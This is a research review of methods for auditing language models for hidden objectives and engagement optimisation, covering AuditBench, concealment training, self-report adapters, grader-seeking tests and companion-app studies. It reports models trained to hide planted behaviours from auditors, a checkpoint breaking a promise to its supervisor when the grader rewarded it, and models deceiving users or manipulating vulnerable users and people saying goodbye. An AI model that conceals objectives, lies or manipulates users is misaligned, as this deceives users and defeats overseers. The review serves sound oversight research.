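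Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 strange preferences of reward models, including chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. They then fine-tuned the model on replies that catered to the preferences, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and teach the model to hide it. As a test, they left a few preferences out of these later stages. A model that had only picked up habits would ignore those few, whereas a model with the general objective would cater to them too, because the documents had covered them. The replica did cater to them, which is fairly good evidence that this kind of training plants an objective and not just a collection of habits.

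*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. This shows that auditors can succeed, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often they would.

Training against disclosure greatly reduced what the replica revealed. Before that stage, a user who asked the replica about its odd phrasing got the correct explanation, that reward models favoured it. Afterwards, its answer described the same habit as a flexible approach to communication. Auditors can try to get around this by having the model write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. On the original model, these techniques revealed something about the preferences in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the replica, they worked before the concealment training but almost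 never after it.

A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature inside the replica that was active when the replica catered to a preference. The replication team didn't run an auditing game, so it doesn't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Auditing games played by human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. AuditBench replaces the human team with an AI agent, which researchers can restart as often as they like.

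Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they fine-tuned one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers told every model that it was PRISM-4.

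Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked. To train them to conceal it, the researchers used an automated attacker to elicit replies that revealed it, had another model rewrite those replies without the disclosure, and trained on the rewritten conversations. A stronger version of this training also used the original replies as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

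The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, it submitted up to ten descriptions of that model's hidden behaviour. A separate model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

Eight of those sets used only black-box access, meaning the agent could send text to the model and read its replies. The other five gave white-box access, which also lets an auditor read or alter the model's internal activity.

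| What the agent had | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion in bulk | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages in bulk | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled replies in bulk | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without a chat template. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. When these techniques were used in bulk, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and gave the agent all the results. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent neglected them. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

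None of the white-box tools matched the three bulk techniques. Steering a model towards honesty made the results worse, because steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those. Other white-box tools helped on the easiest models. For example, the agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either bulk text completion or bulk prefilling.

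Open weights can still help an auditor. Text completion and user messages both require control over the chat template, which users of a commercial chatbot normally lack but anyone who downloads a model has. The low scores for white-box tools may also reflect the agent's limitations. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases, the autoencoder listed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well.

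### Why demonstrations were harder to audit

The way researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the auditing tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and the stronger concealment training. In that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

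The likely explanation is that the documents teach the model a description of the behaviour. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's flattery can write another one. Bulk text completion, which gives it many chances to do so, revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. A model trained on demonstrations has learned to flatter, but its training contained no text describing the habit, so the auditor has to observe the flattery itself.

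Commercial post-training is more like the demonstrations. Developers train on conversations, comparisons and scores, and normally leave the instructions they gave annotators out of the training data. The headline figure of 58.0% is therefore probably too optimistic for a commercial chatbot. However, a developer who optimised for engagement might never have trained the model to hide that objective. Ordinary chat succeeded about a third of the time on demonstration-trained models with the weaker concealment training.

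### Emotional bonding and other relevant behaviours

One of the 14 behaviours is close to what people fear from engagement optimisation. The "emotional bond" models steer conversations towards an emotional connection so that the user becomes attached. The agent reliably found this behaviour, like flattery and self-promotion, through ordinary chat, because the models showed it in their replies. Training them not to confess therefore made little difference.

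Unlike a plan to sabotage code, which can stay hidden until the right moment, an objective such as keeping people talking has to affect what the model says to users. An auditor who talks to the model the way users do will therefore encounter it too.

That last condition is hard to meet, as some of the other behaviours show. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. The agent usually found the behaviour once it could make the models write many user messages, because some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. (Barbero and colleagues used a similar technique to extract training data.) Ordinary chat would also rarely expose a chatbot that became clingy only with lonely users, but the same technique might, if lonely users had been common in the training conversations.

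Another behaviour was growing much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri transcripts described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A third was deferring to users who were wrong, which resembles the fault in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. The agent found this deference in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and 41 of 64 with the Petri transcripts.

The planted bonding behaviour was also strong, because the researchers had filled the training data with clear examples. Commercial training might only make a model end somewhat more of its replies with a question, and an auditor could read every one of those questions without noticing anything odd.

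### Training a model to report on itself

An auditor could avoid much of this searching if the model answered truthfully when asked about its objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to instill this honesty by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. The model gave a wrong answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it answered honestly when the user asked whether its reply had been true.

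They then gave the model long tasks, each with a second goal that they told it to keep confidential. In one, it was a tutor that had to get the user's email address. In another, it was a travel assistant that had to book American Airlines even when other flights were much cheaper. After each task, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a planted objective. The fine-tuned version admitted it almost every time and made almost no false confessions, for an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of confessions that were true, and 1 is perfect). Under further questioning, it disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task.

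Honesty about school facts therefore carried over to a very different situation. This worked only when the model had made the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit errors they had supplied, it revealed no details of its objectives. The fine-tuning also made the model less obedient. It followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the goal secret was itself a system instruction, so some confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was not the main cause.

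The main limitation for checking training is that the objectives were in the prompt, so the model could read its secret goal as it answered. A reward used in training leaves no such text, and Li and colleagues warn that their results might not extend to trained-in objectives. The method seems better suited to finding a hidden instruction, such as a system prompt that tells a chatbot to keep users talking.

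In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the add-on that Goel and colleagues had used to make models describe their own changes. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each trained to have a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on that made each version describe its own. They could then attach it to a version whose behaviour the auditor did not know. On an earlier release of AuditBench, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

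The add-on works less well when the behaviour was already in the model from which all the versions were made. In two tests, it reported such behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. Someone auditing a downloaded chatbot would usually face the harder case, unless the developer had also released an earlier version.

Self-reports can also be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the add-on against seven other planted behaviours. It missed some, and in those cases it consistently reported behaviours the models didn't have. Their own version detected all seven, but it needs the dataset used to train the model, which outsiders don't have.

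### Setting the grader against the user

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish between explanations that fit the same transcripts, such as a habit of flattery and the pursuit of approval. They asked whether a model does what its users and developers want, or what it believes will score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two usually coincide in training, so the researchers made them conflict by changing what the model believed.

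They wrote thousands of synthetic documents in which, for example, the grader favours one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style $f$:

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

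Here $R$ is the share of answers that use $f$, and the logit of $R$ is $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive result means the model's answers favor the grader's preference. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models generalized it to everyone else.

To check the method, the researchers planted a different loyalty in each of three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: to the grader, to users and to OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the loyalties to the grader and to the leadership on all four sets of coding tasks. It identified the loyalty to users on only one set, and on the other three the model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the planted model, because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with and had learned the loyalty to users least well. That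 is plausible, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have seen only the misleading result.

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the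 early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one.

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward. The evidence comes from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 model OpenAI released.

Because the researchers invented the grader's preferences, the experiment also shows only how far the model follows a grader, not what its real grader rewarded in training. Someone could adapt it to engagement by teaching one copy of a chatbot that graders reward long conversations and users want short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy then prolonged its chats, it would be optimising for engagement when taught that graders reward it, but its developer might never have rewarded engagement.

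### From planted models to commercial ones

Planted behaviours are in most ways easier for auditors to find than those produced by commercial training. Each AuditBench model has one behaviour, added by a short round of fine-tuning, and narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may emerge more diffusely and be harder to find. They therefore vary how they plant and conceal the behaviours, and advise against trusting a tool that works on only one type of model.

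The auditing agent also knew from its instructions that there was something to find. In a real audit, part of the difficulty is deciding whether an oddity means anything. To include this difficulty, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two of which they had not. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

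The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual conversations. But the models without sabotage sometimes misbehaved too, and the difference disappeared in the averages and the summary report. The auditor found it by reading the worst transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues stress that they had not trained the sabotaging models to conceal anything, so the result supports confidence only about detecting open sabotage.

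AuditBench's ten-guess rule is also generous, since a run counted as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. The agent did have to name a specific behaviour and its trigger, and the judge was supposed to reject vague answers. But a regulator that made ten accusations against a company and got nine wrong would soon lose credibility.

A more fundamental limitation for verifying training is that an audit can find a behaviour without finding the reward that caused it. Shenoy and colleagues attached their add-on to the replica of the reward-pleasing model and asked it 100 general questions. With the add-on, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective that connected them. An auditor with that list would know that the model adds film recommendations and decimal places, but would have to guess why.

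While checking their transcripts, the AuditBench researchers noticed that some models didn't stop at the end of a reply. They made up the user's next message and sometimes responded to it. The cause was a bug that trained the models to imitate a user's message in about 11% of the examples for the stronger concealment training. The researchers could establish this because they had the training data. An outsider might well have suspected a reward for longer conversations. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

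### What a failed search proves

Blind audits make it possible to estimate how much an inspector learns from finding nothing. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden habit, and $s$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{habit} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, then searches for one and finds nothing. If the search detects hidden objectives 58% of the time, the inspector's estimate falls to about 30%. At the 22.2% success rate from the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to about 44%.

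Repeating the search helps less than one might hope, because an auditor tends to overlook the same things each time. If runs were independent, sixteen of them with a 22.2% success rate each would all miss a habit only 2% of the time. But with ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and hardly ever found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. An average success rate hides this difference, and an inspector can't know in advance whether a commercial model's habits are easy or hard to find.

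A null result can be much stronger when the test targets a specific behaviour in a specific situation. Suppose an inspector samples $n$ conversations in which a user says goodnight, and the model never tries to prolong one. The true rate of that behaviour is then below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 conversations. This bound covers only conversations like those in the sample, so it could fail for users who sound lonelier, or if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

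Audits have also missed behaviour that was planted on purpose. Shenoy and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately, and none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. Their own add-on later reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of these models' answers, compared with 15.8% for models without the behaviour. A null result therefore depends on the methods available at the time, and an audit that finds nothing is worth repeating as they improve.

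Similarly, Højmark and colleagues write that if their method found nothing in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model lacked the tendency or the set-up was poor. They had to revise their documents and training many times before the method gave reliable results. An inspector with open weights could reduce this doubt by planting a mild engagement habit in a copy of the model under investigation and checking whether the search finds it. If it does, finding nothing in the original is stronger evidence that nothing is there, at least for habits of that kind and strength.

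A developer may have rewarded engagement during training even if an exhaustive search of the finished model's behaviour finds no sign of it. The reward may have been too weak to have a lasting effect, or later training may have reversed its effect.

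## Models known to have been trained on engagement signals

In AuditBench, researchers chose which behaviours to train into the models. A company that trains for engagement usually chooses only an outcome, such as a longer chat or a thumbs-up, and training reinforces whatever behaviour produces it. A few companies have published cases of this kind, and academic groups have created others with simulated users. Because the training signal is public in each case, outsiders can see what behaviour followed and judge whether they would recognise it in a chatbot whose training is secret.

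Some of these signals measure whether a user kept talking or came back another day. Others measure approval, such as a rating or an emoji. Training on one kind can change a chatbot's behavior in the opposite direction from training on the other.

### Rewards for longer chats and return visits

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually open account of rewarding a chatbot for how long users keep talking to it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Using the app's logs, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, and as unengaging otherwise. They then trained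 a small reward model to predict the label. Whenever a user wrote, GPT-J drafted four replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

In live tests against the same chatbot without a reward model, the average conversation became about 51% longer when the reward model had learned from 12 million replies. The largest increase was about 70%. A separate 30-day test compared three labels, each with its own group of new users:

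| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Users who ask for a different reply are probably dissatisfied with the first one, and avoiding replies that prompt such requests brought users back but hardly lengthened their chats. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar pattern for Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, where users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions overall. The Zo result is only a correlation, whereas Chai assigned its users to groups at random.

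Star ratings were a poor substitute for either. When Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on them, conversations got longer by at most 9.8%. A model trained to predict the top rating, four stars, increased length by 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so that label contained little information.

Irvine and colleagues don't describe how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. The chosen replies may have asked more questions, ended on cliffhangers or been better written. The case is good evidence that a developer can lengthen chats by rewarding longer ones, but it doesn't show which behaviours an inspector should look for. Chai released its models and labelled conversations, so someone could still give the reward model pairs of replies and see which kinds it scores higher.

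The method also left GPT-J's weights unchanged. If a draft has some feature with probability $q$, and the reward model always prefers drafts with that feature, then the user sees it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^4$$

If a separate model chooses between a chatbot's drafts and prefers those that end with a question, a chatbot that ends half its drafts that way would end 94% of its messages with a question. A preferred habit found in 1% of drafts would appear in 3.9% of messages, and a habit the chatbot never shows could not appear. An inspector who downloaded the chatbot's weights would not find the preference, because it is in the separate model.

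Meta went further with the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, built on Llama 3.1 with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Meta's process combines the direct, proxy and selection routes. Small models trained on logs predict whether a user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and their scores help select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and these rankings supply the main reward for reinforcement learning. The team then tests new versions on real users for a week.

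The team measured breadth, which is how regularly the average user was active during the test, and depth, which is the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from letting the characters generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, rather than from changes to how they talked.

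Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% in real users' conversations. Replies stayed roughly the same length. The team was also correcting faults in the data throughout, so it is hard to say how much the engagement signals caused these changes. A developer with no interest in engagement might want most of them too. Nie and colleagues tracked twelve measures across versions, but none covered how often a reply ended with a question or how the characters responded to a goodbye.

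Version 12 was the exception to the rising figures. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and one sign of this was a surge in emoji. The team afterwards kept this rate below 65%. A chatbot may therefore have had more aggressive engagement training than its predecessor even if people use it less.

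### Hearts and thumbs-ups

Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), rewarded approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart emoji, which people attach to about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with return visits. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The reward model predicted only hearts, so someone inspecting the training code would have found an approval signal but might not have learned why the team chose it.

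The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to hearts. The team then compared the versions, using at least a million prompts from real users for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
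| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was a rise from about 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. For the smaller increase, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even if one person sent many of them.

The trained models became more cheerful, and the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn, often with phrases such as "sending love". Han and colleagues attribute the goodbyes to users' tendency to leave a heart emoji as they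 finish a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one.

The team had chosen this signal partly for its link to retention, but the model learned to end conversations when trained on it. An inspector who counted follow-up questions would have judged the heart-trained models less likely than the baseline to have learned from user feedback. Han and colleagues don't report whether people talked for less time or returned less often.

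OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of training on user approval, but also the least precisely documented. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account a few days later listed user ratings, changes to memory and fresher data as possible causes. OpenAI published neither the weight given to the ratings nor a measure of how much the flattery increased.

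A small change in weights can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. A user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward scores a frank reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the frank reply's advantage is

$$0.5(1-w) - 0.8w = 0.5 - 1.3w$$

The frank reply's advantage is 0.11 at $w = 0.3$ and −0.085 at $w = 0.45$. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalised objective gives the frank reply three times as often as the flattering one at $w = 0.3$, and the flattering reply more than twice as often as the frank one at $w = 0.45$.

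Data from Meta's characters supports OpenAI's explanation. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-ups usually come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict them learns to score flattery highly. They also found that such models score long answers above clarifying questions, because users skip the question and rate the answer that follows. They give no figures for either effect, but because of these findings they kept the predictors out of the reinforcement learning reward.

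OpenAI also looked at usage when deciding whether to release the GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going". The ratings might have caused this behavior, or OpenAI might have picked a version that happened to have it. Finding out which happened would require test results for the rejected versions, which outsiders would normally need legal powers to obtain.

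OpenAI first responded to the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored the older model. For a short time, someone testing ChatGPT would have seen milder behaviour from the same weights. People could also become attached to GPT-4o without the withdrawn update. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, many months after removing the April update, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, and some of them objected to losing it (Fortune, 2026).

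### Simulated users and audiences

The company studies give averages over large numbers of people, which could hide serious harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) used simulated vulnerable people, because deliberately training a chatbot to exploit real ones would be unethical. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to another language model, which played the user and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained Llama towards the approved conversations and away from the others, then repeated the process with the updated model. The models are old and small by current standards, but the design is still useful.

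The model learned to please users in different ways depending on the task. When users said they wanted to use drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them. When a flight booking failed, it told the user it had succeeded. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme, and left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

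In the most relevant experiment, only some simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. It still did so when the researchers removed the explicit description of those users as gullible.

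Standard tests for sycophancy barely detected this behaviour. A behaviour that affects only vulnerable users, even if it affects all of them, raises the overall rate by just two percentage points. An inspector would need about 150 randomly chosen user profiles to have a 95% chance of including one vulnerable user, and would then have to read that user's conversation. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could recognise the more obvious harm, but the test required conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer has.

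Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. When another model filtered out dishonest conversations about bookings, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated feedback is. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the danger requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice. They also rewarded the model for approval, in conversations of one or two exchanges. When they tried to optimise over up to ten steps, training became unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can lead to selective manipulation, but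 weaker evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for keeping someone talking.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for an audience's preference with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between two messages, and El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the winning one. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

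After training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a reported relative increase of 188.6%, while the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the original. Across two models and five kinds of misbehaviour, the rate rose in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though its posts became more popular.

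When Qwen was trained to write sales pitches with the simpler method, its misrepresentation of products rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it became hardly any better at winning customers. Some of the increase may therefore have come from fine-tuning the model on its own pitches, regardless of which ones won. Fine-tuning a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this effect from the effect of selecting winners. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is some evidence that the simulated audience resembled real people, at least for sales.

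"Engagement" in this experiment means being chosen over one rival message, which is closer to a measure of approval than of time spent. Simulated users could also help developers reward behaviour over longer periods. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model trained on platform logs to predict how a user will react to the next item. The data came from 2.5 million users, and each example includes a 150-step history. A developer with a similar simulator for chatbots could reward replies for their predicted effect many turns later, without waiting for real users to come back.

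### Warmth without an engagement reward

Flattery would be a useful sign of training on user feedback if it appeared only after such training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested another possible cause. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o on the result. The fine-tuning did not reward ratings, conversation length or return visits.

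The training set was small, at 1,617 conversations according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The warm models still made more mistakes on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an error rate 7.43 percentage points higher on average. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which probably refers to particular models or conditions.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

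In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asked whether the Moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and cited the overwhelming evidence. The warm version replied that there were many differing opinions.

To check whether fine-tuning of any kind would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model on one test. Both results make general damage from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation.

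The control has two limitations. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, so the training may have taught something close to agreement along with a friendlier tone. Developers had also already post-trained the five models, and the warm examples may have strengthened a tendency to flatter that came from earlier preference data. Neither limitation changes the main finding for an inspector, that a developer can make a model noticeably more sycophantic without adding any engagement signal.

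Ibrahim and colleagues also produced a weaker and less consistent version of the effect by telling models to be warm in the system prompt. Flattery in a deployed chatbot may therefore come from instructions that the company could quickly remove, rather than from training.

### How specific each behaviour is

How strongly a behaviour points to engagement training depends on how much more common it is in chatbots that had such training than in those that didn't:

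$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{engagement training})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no engagement training})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that a chatbot was trained on engagement by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the behaviour. Suppose that 80% of engagement-trained chatbots flatter their users, and 60% of other chatbots do. Seeing flattery would then raise a 50% probability of engagement training only to 57%. If 30% of engagement-trained chatbots discouraged users from leaving, compared with 3% of others, seeing that behaviour would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but the known cases give some idea of which behaviours are closer to the first example and which to the second.

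Discouraging departure looks the most promising, because a developer who rewards clarity, warmth or approval has little reason to produce it. Yet none of the published cases measured it, including Chai's and Meta's, where the developers rewarded continued conversation. (Surveys of deployed chatbots have looked for it directly.)

Selective targeting is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator judging it, but can learn a lot about a user from the conversation. Behaviour tailored to one person's weaknesses therefore suggests that the model was trained on user feedback. But the warm models also did worse with sad users, and training on Ai2's public preference data made a model more flattering towards people with nonsensical physics ideas, so behaviour confined to certain users can have other causes.

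| Behaviour | Known training signals that produced it | How specific it is to engagement training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Thumbs-up ratings, according to OpenAI; simulated approval; training for warmth alone | Low |
| Follow-up questions | No clear case of an increase; training on heart reactions roughly halved them | Low, since ordinary post-training also teaches models to ask what users want |
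| Discouraging departure | No published measurement in these cases; heart reactions led to early goodbyes | Probably high for rewards based on time, but untested |
| Claims of affection | Heart reactions, which encouraged phrases such as "sending love" | Low, since developers also design companion characters to be affectionate |
| Selective targeting | Simulated approval from a vulnerable minority | Moderate; it suggests feedback from users, which may be approval and not time |

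## Signs of engagement optimisation in deployed chatbots

Of the behaviours in the known cases, discouraging users from leaving looked the most specific to engagement training, but no company that published such training had measured this behaviour. Outside researchers have measured it in commercial products whose training is secret. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, reply when a user says goodbye.

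In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones. An app therefore often has a clear cue that a heavy user is about to leave.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. Two researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and almost always agreed.

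| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Who the "user" was talking to |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | A randomly chosen popular character |
| Talkie | 57.0% | A randomly chosen popular character |
| Replika | 31.0% | A companion on a new profile |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | A randomly chosen popular character |
| Chai | 13.5% | A chatbot reached through the developer interface |
| Flourish | 0% | A wellness companion reached through the developer interface |

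The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer or described holding the user back. No person was trying to leave in these chats, although the paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells". The rates show how the apps treat a new user after a short chat, which is useful evidence about their default behaviour.

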